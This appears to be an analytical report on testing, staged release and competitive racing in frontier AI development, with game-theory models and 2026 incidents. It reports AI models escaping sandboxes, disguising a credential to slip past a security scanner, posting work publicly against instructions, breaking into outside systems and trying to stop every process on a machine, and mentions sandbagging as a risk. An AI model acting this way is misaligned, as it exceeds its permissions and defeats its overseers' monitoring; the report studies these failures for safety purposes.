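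Some faults appear only under conditions that a sealed test excludes, such as live websites, colleagues' files, strangers who reply, or days of uninterrupted work. For instance, the agents that attacked Hugging Face could leave messages for one another, and a test of a single agent would not have shown how they behaved as a group.

When testers restore these conditions, they also bring back the danger, as AISI's July incident showed. AISI now controls internet access more tightly, which makes its tests safer but less like a real attack.

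Testers can imitate some of what containment leaves out. Järviniemi and colleagues reproduced much of Mythos 5's behaviour without involving real people, so the fault could be detected in isolation. But they knew what to look for because it had already happened. It is much harder to build an imitation that will reveal a fault nobody has thought of.

For some questions, evidence from real work is better than evidence from tests. An exercise can show that a model speeds up one piece of research, but only a company that uses the model can find out whether its researchers get more done. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before release to judge how far it could automate AI research. METR could send requests to the model, and Anthropic gave it some further information in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. By 23 September, METR had concluded that the model was a substantial step above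 Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR based its conclusion about checkable tasks mainly on what Anthropic had told it and on one exercise, in which the model had to speed up the training of a small language model. METR now refers readers to its later assessment of Anthropic, which drew on much more information from inside the company.

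### How little a clean record proves

Suppose that testers run a model 3,000 times, that the runs are independent, and that it never fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting through one run without a failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. At 95% confidence, the testers can rule out any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the solution of

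(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which is about 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: after a clean record, divide 3 by the number of runs.

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would be excellent for a person, but for a system that people use a billion times a week, it would mean a million failures a week, or about 100 a minute. The true rate might be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 test runs without a failure are too few to distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails once in 1,000 uses.

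| Independent runs without a failure | Highest rate still possible (95% confidence) | Failures a week at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,150 | 1 in 380 | 2.6 million |
| 2,300 | 1 in 770 | 1.3 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The first two rows correspond to a real audit. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Mythos Preview's system card, reports that Anthropic's main behavioural audit of the model had 2,300 sessions covering about 1,150 scenarios. Two sessions on the same scenario are not fully independent. If they always ended the same way, the second would add nothing, and the audit would provide only as much information as about 1,150 independent runs.

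Evaluation awareness makes the sample smaller still. Suppose a tester counts only runs in which the model never considered that it might be in an evaluation. If that leaves 4% of 3,000 runs, the tester has 120, and even if the model passes all of them, its failure rate could plausibly be 1 in 40. This rule is probably too strict, since a model can wonder whether it is being tested and then behave normally. But it shows why a few convincing tests are more useful than many unconvincing ones.

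How bad a million failures a week would be depends on what counts as a failure. If most were wrong dates in a summary, people would be annoyed and check the dates. But if even one in 10,000 were a serious attack on somebody's computer, there would be 100 such attacks every week.

A falling failure rate can also mislead if people use the model more. *Overview*, from the same summary of the Mythos Preview system card, says that destructive actions fell to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier. At that rate, a model given about 30 times as many tasks in which it could destroy something would take as many destructive actions as the earlier one, and a more capable model can do more damage with each. In its April 2026 risk report, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also said that the company was using it more autonomously than any earlier model.

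Testers can do better than the table suggests because they concentrate on scenarios where a model is likely to go wrong, rather than choosing at random. An audit session with no failures should therefore count for more than an ordinary conversation with none. Nobody knows how much more, so the result can't be converted into a failure rate for ordinary use.

Researchers can also search the records of training and earlier tests, which far outnumber the sessions in any audit. After finding that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these, mostly by looking for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents in all. Most of the runs showed no sign that the model could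 have reached a real system, so four in 481 million should not be read as a failure rate. Even a large search can miss incidents. Anthropic's earlier search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident, which dated from January, because the search left out a set of runs with internet access.

### What OpenAI learned from limited use

In its July 2026 account of a long-running model, OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do. It says a developer should therefore test a model, let a few people use it under close monitoring, and turn whatever goes wrong into new tests before giving it to more people. The company calls this iterative deployment.

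The model could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. OpenAI let some of its staff use it. The existing tests had not prepared them for what it did when something blocked its progress.

In one case, the model was looking for faster ways to train a small language model as part of a public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but participants in the competition were supposed to submit theirs on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the competition's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the work publicly. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle.

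In another case, the model discovered that other systems had solved its problem and that their solutions were private. It tried to retrieve them from the computers that ran the evaluation. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model disguised a credential so that the scanner would not recognise it. It described this openly in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. No single step looked alarming enough to stop, so OpenAI now monitors whole sequences of actions.

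OpenAI paused access. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this one to remember them better. It also built new tests from the failures and let the monitor pause a session. Then it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. One missed action was an attempt to shut down every process that the model had permission to stop on its machine. It did no damage because the command timed out, so the low severity was partly due to luck.

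This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests had missed serious faults, but weaker evidence that only use could have found them. The GitHub episode took place during an internal evaluation, and a sealed sandbox with an imitation of GitHub might have produced the same behaviour without publishing anything. Nobody designing the tests had thought to give a very persistent model two contradictory instructions and then leave it alone for an hour. Such combinations come up all the time in real work without anyone having to think of them.

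OpenAI also found that when a model improved on tests built from real incidents, it then behaved more safely in actual use. This supports both the company's method and contained study. Testers got new ideas from actual use, and could then study the same fault repeatedly in containment, where it did no harm.

Limited use also provides far more runs than a typical audit. If 200 employees each give a model 25 tasks a day for 20 working days, that makes 100,000 tasks. If no failures were recorded, that would rule out failure rates above 1 in 33,000, provided that the tasks were independent and somebody would have noticed a failure. Ordinary use also shows how often safeguards interfere with legitimate work. Pogorelec reports that in early testing across Anthropic's own products, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic needed realistic requests to measure this.

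### Staged release

Staged release applies the same idea to people outside the company. OpenAI made the practice well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text fairly convincingly. In February, the company published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the largest to produce misleading text in bulk. It published bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Between releases, outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and how well people could detect it. But because OpenAI was publishing the weights, if a version had turned out to be dangerous, the company could have withheld the larger ones but not taken back the copies people already had.

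In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their frontier models and sell access, which they can withdraw. They also vary the safeguards by user group. Anthropic's Mythos models are the best example, because access to them widened in several steps over the year.

In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to partners working on cyber defence, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The company still published a system card, its first for a model that was not generally available. The programme was mainly meant to give defenders a head start, and finding out whether the model was trustworthy was a secondary benefit.

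In August, the company opened the newer Mythos 5 to more security teams, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) describes a service that looks for vulnerabilities in businesses' software, with safeguards and mandatory human review.

In November, Anthropic again split a new model into Fable for everyone and Mythos for approved users. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations can apply to use Mythos for beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. Business customers can also use Mythos without applying, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. Anthropic controls what these customers can do with the model instead of checking each one.

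The partners have learned things that a laboratory test could not have shown. Anthropic's own benchmark measures whether a model can rediscover 1,829 published flaws, and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has used successive Claude models all year to look for unknown flaws. One of its engineers said that each round left fewer and subtler bugs, and that Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures. Finding new bugs in a browser that earlier models have already searched is a harder test than the benchmark, though a quotation in a product announcement is bound to be favourable.

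In Anthropic's form of staged release, the model changes as access widens, so experience with one model is only partial evidence about the next. The GPT-2 release mostly avoided this problem because OpenAI widened access to larger versions of a single design that did not change during the year. Anthropic's partners started with Mythos Preview, and by the time access had widened, the model was Mythos 5 and then Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5 reached outside its weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, but the next large change could be an increase.

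### When mistakes can be undone

Developers can learn from a failure in use only if they and everyone else survive it. Someone has to notice the failure, stop it, and repair the damage. The argument for iterative deployment is very strong when all three are likely, but very weak when any one of them isn't.

| Kind of failure | Can a developer safely learn about it from use? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, needless refusals | Yes | Users notice and can correct them |
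| Deleted files or halted jobs inside the company | Usually | Staff can restore the work if they have backups |
| Private material made public, or a break-in at another company | Only in part | People can remove a page or replace a password, but not recover what others have copied |
| Hidden sabotage of research or of a later model's training | Only if someone discovers it | Everything may appear to be going well |
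| Help with a biological weapon, or the theft of a model's weights | No | Nobody can reliably recall a pathogen or a copied file |

OpenAI's GitHub episode belongs in the third row. Staff closed the submission quickly, but several other participants had already seen it, and a series of record-breaking entries then built on the model's idea. One of these entries came from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same competition. The episode did no harm and probably helped the competition. But the information quickly spread beyond OpenAI's control, and it would have spread just as easily if it had been dangerous.

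OpenAI's confidence that it can notice failures also looks less justified in hindsight. It published its account of learning from monitored use on 20 July 2026. The next day it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which its staff had not noticed while it was happening.

Developers already distinguish between these kinds of harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats from internal use separately. It also gives "diffuse sandbagging" its own assessment. If a model held back a little effort on thousands of research tasks, there would be no single incident to investigate, so the company might learn nothing from months of use. The Frontier Model Forum counts the reversibility of a deployment among the factors that affect when a developer needs to test.

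Catastrophic risks pose a further difficulty because use reveals a rare failure by causing it. If a fault appears once in every 100,000 tasks, the pilot of 100,000 tasks described above has about a 63% chance of revealing it at least once. If the fault deletes a folder, the company learns something valuable with little harm done. But if the fault releases something that kills people, the pilot has the same 63% chance of causing those deaths. A contained test might be much less likely to trigger the fault, but if it does and the containment holds, nobody is hurt.

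A supporter of iterative deployment could argue that milder incidents usually precede disasters, which is a reasonable hope for faults that grow gradually. When the long-running model evaded a scanner to get some solutions, OpenAI learned how persistent it was before it had evaded anything more important. The hope is less reasonable for a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity worth taking. It also fails for a misuser who needs help with a pathogen only once and has every reason to disguise the rest of the conversation as ordinary research.

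A developer can get some of the benefit of use without the worst of these risks. Staff can give the model real work while the company denies it access to the weights, leaves the biology filters on, and requires a person to approve anything that would affect outsiders. These limits make the pilot less realistic because they prevent errors such as publishing the wrong thing. But the model can still try to take the blocked actions, and the company can record every attempt as a failure.

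## Why does competition cut the time spent on study?

Sealed tests, limited pilots and staged release all take time. An extra month of study delays a company's sales by a month, and if the company has competitors, it may also lose customers to them for good. Competition therefore raises the cost of delay, *C* in the earlier formula.

The two companies in the earlier example kept shortening their studies for fear of each other, and both did less study than they wanted. Researchers have examined how this happens using mathematical models of races and, more recently, an experiment in which people played out a race.

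### A leader with a rival close behind

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their race has four ingredients:

- *Capability* is how quickly a team could build the AI if it took no precautions. The leader's margin, *D*, is its capability minus that of the team in second place.
- *Safety*, *s*, is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If that team wins, *s* is also the chance that its AI works without a disaster.
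- A team's *score* is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
- *Enmity*, *e*, is how much a team minds losing, from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of *e* = 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. Safety can represent time spent on contained study, because a team that studies its model for longer finishes later but is less likely to deploy a dangerous one.

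Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader chooses safety *s*. The team in second place can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*. If it goes just below that level, it wins the race and avoids disaster with a probability of about *s* − *D*, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* whenever the leader avoids disaster, or (1 − *e*)*s* on average. Overtaking is worthwhile if

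*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore raise its safety to *D*/*e* without provoking a challenge, but no further. It has no reason to choose less, because a win is worth more to it the safer it is. Since safety can't exceed 1, the leader chooses

*s* = min(1, *D*/*e*).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The table works it out for a margin of 0.2.

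| | *e* = 0.8 | *e* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety, *D*/*e* | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Chance of disaster | 75% | 50% |
| Second team's payoff if it lets the leader win | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Second team's payoff if it overtakes | 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |

In both columns, the rival does equally well whether it overtakes or lets the leader win, so the leader is already as careful as it can be without giving the rival a reason to overtake. If the leader in the first column were as careful as the one in the second, its rival could overtake with a safety level of about 0.3. Overtaking would then be worth 0.3 to the rival, compared with 0.1 for letting the leader win.

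Both teams would be better off if they took every precaution. With *e* = 0.8, the leader's payoff would rise from 0.25 to 1 and the second team's from 0.05 to 0.2. But neither can bring this about alone. If the leader chose complete safety, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.8, and its expected payoff would be almost four times what it would get by letting the leader win. So both teams accept a 75% chance of disaster, even though they dislike disaster and calculate correctly.

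More competitors make the problem worse when everyone's capability is public, because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams competing alone. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, the paper's formula gives a 42% chance of disaster with two teams and 67% with five. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find the same tendency in a different model, where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, a larger share of the industry's resources goes to speed as the number of firms grows, and in a large enough market firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

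The 2013 model is simple, which makes the mechanism clear but limits what the percentages mean. Each team in the model chooses its level of safety once and knows exactly how much safety it will get, whereas a real developer gets uncertain results from study and can change its plans when it sees what a rival does. A team also gets no partial credit for finishing a close second. Nobody knows how to measure *e* for a real company, even though halving it improves safety in the model as much as doubling the leader's margin.

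### Knowing where the rivals are

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. They compared three situations: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows them all. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Highest possible capability and enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
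|---|---|---|---|
| Capability up to 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Capability up to 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, a team that knows nothing has no reason to cut its safety. A cut of 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point, but it would also add a full point to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team already wins, which cancels out the gain. Once the teams learn their positions, some leaders discover that their margin is tiny and give up most of their precautions. Others discover that they are far ahead, but they were already completely safe, so they can't offset the added risk. Learning their positions therefore increases the risk in close races without reducing it in the others.

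The second row describes a race in which skipping precautions matters more than skill, and teams care less about losing. In this race, the danger is greatest when each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team assumes its rival is probably stronger and takes large risks to compensate, even if the rival is just as weak.

Modern developers can't choose the first column, because they already test their own AI systems and publish many of the results. They can choose only between the second and third columns, and the model doesn't show which is generally safer. It is therefore a poor argument for secrecy, even though its most quoted result is about the danger of information.

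### Firms that copy the winners

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds. In each round, a firm chooses to develop safely or unsafely. Safe development costs money, while unsafe development is free and *v* times as fast. Firms earn a little from their products each round, and the first to finish gets a large prize. A firm that is always unsafe loses everything with probability *r*, and one that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk.

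These firms don't work out the best strategy in advance. They meet in pairs, see who does well, and tend to copy the successful ones. When the prize is large and close, the income from each round hardly matters. The payoffs per round are then roughly as follows, if 1 stands for the whole prize divided by the number of rounds a safe firm needs:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
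|---|---|---|
| Safe firm | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe firm | (1 − *r*)*v* | (1 − *r*)*v*/2 |

Two safe firms finish together and share the prize, but a safe firm that races an unsafe one loses and gets nothing. Unsafe firms finish sooner, so they earn more per round if they avoid disaster.

Each firm gets 1/2 if all firms are safe and (1 − *r*)*v*/2 if all are unsafe. The firms are therefore better off all being safe when *r* > 1 − 1/*v*.

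To find out which behaviour spreads, Han and colleagues in effect compare how the two strategies do when half the rivals are safe and half are unsafe. Safe firms do better only if 1/2 + 0 is greater than (1 − *r*)(*v* + *v*/2), which means that *r* > 1 − 1/(3*v*). Between these two values, safe development would be better for all the firms, yet unsafe development takes over:

1 − 1/*v* < *r* < 1 − 1/(3*v*).

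If unsafe firms are 1.5 times as fast, this range of disaster risk runs from 33% to 78%. At a risk of 60%, an unsafe firm gets 0.6 against a safe rival and 0.3 against an unsafe one, while a safe firm gets 0.5 against a safe rival and 0 against an unsafe one. A firm does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, so they all get 0.3, when they would each get 0.5 if they were all safe.

At a risk of 70%, an unsafe firm now gets only 0.45 against a safe rival, less than the 0.5 it would get by being safe too. But against an unsafe rival it still gets about 0.23, while a safe firm gets nothing. A firm would therefore stay safe only if it trusted its rival to do the same. When the risk is above about 67%, distrust is enough to keep the race going, even though no firm would gain by being unsafe against a safe rival.

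With five firms, the upper limit rises from 78% to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe firm, which then wins. Retaliation doesn't help much in a short race. Han and colleagues included firms that start safely and then copy their rival's last move, but an unsafe rival takes the lead in the first round and keeps it.

The result reverses when the prize is so distant that income from each round matters more. Safe development then spreads by itself, sometimes even when the firms would collectively gain from taking more risks. So the pressure to cut study depends heavily on whether companies believe a decisive victory is near.

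The main calculations assume a population of 100 firms that meet at random. These assumptions are hard to defend for frontier AI, because only a few companies train frontier models and they all watch each other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found much less unsafe development when a few firms had many more connections than the rest, but almost no change when every firm had the same small number of connections. These results are encouraging for a large and varied industry, but less so for half a dozen companies that all compete directly.

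Han and colleagues also use the firms' own profits to judge what is best "collectively". With *v* at 1.5 and a disaster risk of 30%, they would count unsafe development as the better outcome, because the firms gain more from faster innovation than they lose from the risk. People who would be harmed by the disaster but have no share of the prize might disagree.

### What people did when they played the race

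In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this game for money. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to represent a company competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also paid more in that round.

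The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or the two players split them if they were tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose in proportion to the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

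The researchers recruited 471 people. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 of them, in 172 pairs, made after the first round. Participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%.

The results didn't support either hypothesis the researchers had registered in advance. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% didn't make people more careful, and participants who had chosen riskier gambles in an earlier task were no more likely to act unsafely in the race. The 10% group is harder to compare with the others because the researchers added it later and its members came from a different mix of countries.

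The clearest other pattern they found was that players responded to their rival's choices. In the simpler versions of the analysis, an unsafe choice by one player more than doubled the odds that the other would choose unsafe development in the next round. This fits the part of Han's model in which distrust keeps the race going.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another that differed only in leaving out the player's first choice (*p* = 0.113). After rounds in which a player had been unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe again. The effect of falling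 behind is best treated as a hypothesis to test in a new experiment.

The rules may also have encouraged players who were behind to choose unsafe development. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a losing player risked nothing by choosing it unless they caught up. However, a real company that is behind can cause a disaster without winning.

The rules also gave players a strong incentive to make an occasional unsafe choice. In a nine-round race between two players who are always safe, each earns 59 points. A player who makes one unsafe choice against a rival who makes none wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that player has only a 10% chance of a setback and can expect about 99 points.

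Every participant had a competitor, so the experiment can't show how much more careful they would have been without one. The stakes were a few pounds, and players risked only their own earnings. The experiment is still useful evidence that people match a rival's risks, which is mostly an assumption in the formal models.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI language models play the same race. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play often reacted quite differently to risk and to their opponents, and some could state the rules but lost track of the score. Simulated players are therefore a poor substitute for a larger experiment with people, ideally people who manage real research.

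### When rivals can respond

If people respond to a rival's last move, they might also reward a rival's restraint. Whether companies would do the same depends partly on how a shared danger affects their decisions.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt every competitor equally doesn't affect a firm's incentive to race. The catastrophe would be as bad for the firm if it came second as if it came first, so it cancels out when the firm compares the two outcomes. This is right if the firm can't change the chance of a catastrophe. But if its own restraint makes one less likely, it has a selfish reason to slow down.

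Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms in that position. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and both firms are in danger whenever the leading firm's capability gets too far ahead of it. Either firm can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. What they do depends on how the danger of racing compares with the profit they would give up by keeping pace with safety research:

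- If the danger is low, both firms race. Slowing down would cost them more than it protected.
- If the danger is high, constant racing is no longer stable. A leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.
- In between, both outcomes are stable. A firm races if it expects its rival to race, and slows down if it expects its rival to respond in kind.

Let *a* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *b* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Slowing down alone costs a firm (1 − *g*)*a* in profit growth. Slowing down together costs each firm only (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), because each benefits from the other's restraint. Whether firms race depends on how the effective rate of disaster compares with these two amounts. With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, firms race if the rate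 is below 0.5, may either race or slow down if it is between 0.5 and 1, and do not race constantly if it is above 1.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example at 0.9, near the top of the middle range. If its rival will never slow down, a leader expects 0.3396 units of profit from slowing down for a while and 0.3448 from racing. The difference is about 1.5%, enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing. If each firm expected the other to show restraint, both would earn more and neither would be in danger.

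In Fudenberg and Koh's model, seeing a rival's progress makes restraint easier, contrary to the best-known result from 2013. The results differ because the teams in the 2013 model chose once and could use information only to decide how much safety to give up, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other. If each firm sees only the models its rival has deployed, it can build a secret lead, which is more tempting the longer the rival takes to react. Companies today are much closer to this last case, since they make new decisions every few weeks and their best internal models can be months ahead of their public ones.

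Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition shortens the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. He estimates that three competing companies would get through this period in 18 months. If they all followed one rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

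Gan separates two causes of the difference. Each company wants to be first, and each counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The desire to be first accounts for about 65% of the gap in catastrophe risk, averaged over the two orders in which he removes the causes. If the original risk is 25%, that share falls to 44%. A company could therefore move too fast for everyone's good even if it didn't care about being first.

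Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, and set the strength of competition so that the companies in his model would move at that speed. Only the 69 months is a result of the model, and it depends on those inputs, so the direction of the result is more credible than the exact difference of four years and three months.

### What the models leave out

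All these models simplify, and their omissions don't all bias them in the same direction. Two of the omissions probably make competition look more destructive than it is.

The first correction is that study can improve the product. In the 2013 model, all safety work slows a team down. But a company that discovers why its model deletes files or ignores instructions can fix a fault that customers would have complained about. Suppose such fixes make up for half the time spent on safety, so that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by only half a unit. The rival then has to give up twice as much safety to overtake, and the leader can choose a safety level of 2*D*/*e*. With a margin of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.5. This correction is large for everyday faults but much smaller for dangers that customers never see, such as sabotage of the company's own research.

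Accidents can also cost a company money before anyone wins the race, because customers may leave and victims may sue. Han and colleagues model a mild form of this, in which people who discover that a firm is unsafe refuse its products for a round. This restrains firms when the prize is distant but hardly affects them when it is near, because the lost income is trivial compared with winning. The models therefore overstate how much competition reduces safety at companies that depend on next year's sales, though perhaps not at a company that expects to build something decisive within months.

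Companies have less reason to be careful when a disaster would mostly harm outsiders. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster destroys everything the teams could have gained, which gives them a strong reason to avoid it. A real company might survive a disaster whose victims were mostly other people. If a disaster instead left each team with half the value of a win, the same derivation would give the leader a safety level of *D*/(2*e*). With a margin (*D*) of 0.2 and enmity (*e*) of 0.4, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. When outsiders bear most of the harm, the models therefore overestimate how careful companies will be and underestimate how much is lost when they fail. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find restraint easier if they took social losses into account, so executives who care about the public could offset some of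 this effect.

If firms learn from each other, the models of competition could be wrong in either direction. When one company publishes a fault it found in its AI model, others can look for the same fault without repeating the whole study, so the same weeks of study improve safety more. Gan finds that sharing capability discoveries could also help. In his model, if every company published them immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace they would have chosen together.

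But companies usually learn from each other slowly and incompletely. A follower may copy enough of the leader's work to narrow the gap while both still hope to win. If this halves the leader's margin from 0.2 to 0.1, its safety at an enmity of 0.8 falls from 0.25 to 0.125. A leader that expects to be copied will have less time for study than its current lead would otherwise allow.

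## Does a careful developer fall behind, and does that justify going ahead?

The race models predict that a company with a rival close behind will give up precautions to stay ahead. In 2026, however, OpenAI twice halted some of its most important training while its rivals continued theirs. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused development over safety. Two short halts at one company are limited evidence of how far a developer falls behind by waiting, but there was hardly any evidence before them.

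### What OpenAI stopped, and what it lost

Neither halt stopped everything.

| When (2026) | What OpenAI stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident in July | Research runs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access; for two weeks, RL training of its latest models intended for release | Other research, and work on customers' products |
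| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | Work on Astra that met them, including preparations for release |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| From 20 September | The run in which an agent had reached the internet | Other training, for five more days |
| 25 September to 1 October | All other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and use of them with tools | ChatGPT and the paid service for outside developers |

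OpenAI lifted the August restrictions gradually. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume. On 1 September it announced that the large run had restarted, though it was still holding back some smaller experiments. It released Astra on 3 September.

September's halt was shorter and broader. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Because the model did get online, the company decided to stop until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences again by attacking them. OpenAI will not resume the run that caused the problem. It plans to start a new one with more measures against such behaviour, although the old run already penalised escapes.

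The two halts lasted about three weeks, counting only the periods when OpenAI stopped a whole class of training. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to "hit pause" again.

Some of this time was productive. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how agents testing the new defences found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February without knowing it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They have now released one, which makes people who never use OpenAI's products safer too.

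Astra also behaved better in tests than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave both models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment, with a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. The halts can't explain all of the improvement, because OpenAI attributes it to several long-running projects, some of which began with changes to pretraining.

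OpenAI has not published the cost of the halts. Experts told Fortune in early August that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company that trains frontier models. Lost research time must have cost far more, given how much computing power Astra-class models lost in August. Nobody outside the company can say how long the slowdown made customers wait. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) points out that the timing of the release was unclear before the slowdown, so there is no original date to compare with.

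Rivals did try to benefit. In the week of Astra's release, Anthropic introduced updated versions of Fable and Mythos that interrupted customers less. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that, by Anthropic's figures, interventions fell by 85% on medical and biological questions and by about 60% on cybersecurity for some users. OpenAI was meanwhile warning that Astra's safeguards might stop legitimate work. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which made it a bad time to frustrate customers more than a competitor did.

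Yet there is no sign that OpenAI lost its place. Astra set a record on arrival in AISI's test of mathematics without written working, so it did not come too late to compete. This shows only that a leading company can survive about three weeks of partial halts, and OpenAI might have been further ahead without them.

Caution may even have helped OpenAI keep its staff. Several senior people who worked on safety or ethics had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argues that more researchers would have left without the pause. He can't prove that, but if he is right, the race models omit a disadvantage of hurrying, which is that it can drive researchers away.

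### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause a model's development and deployment if the model was about to reach a new level of capability before the safeguards for that level were ready. Anthropic made this promise in the first version of its scaling policy, published in September 2023, which defined the levels and the safeguards each would require.

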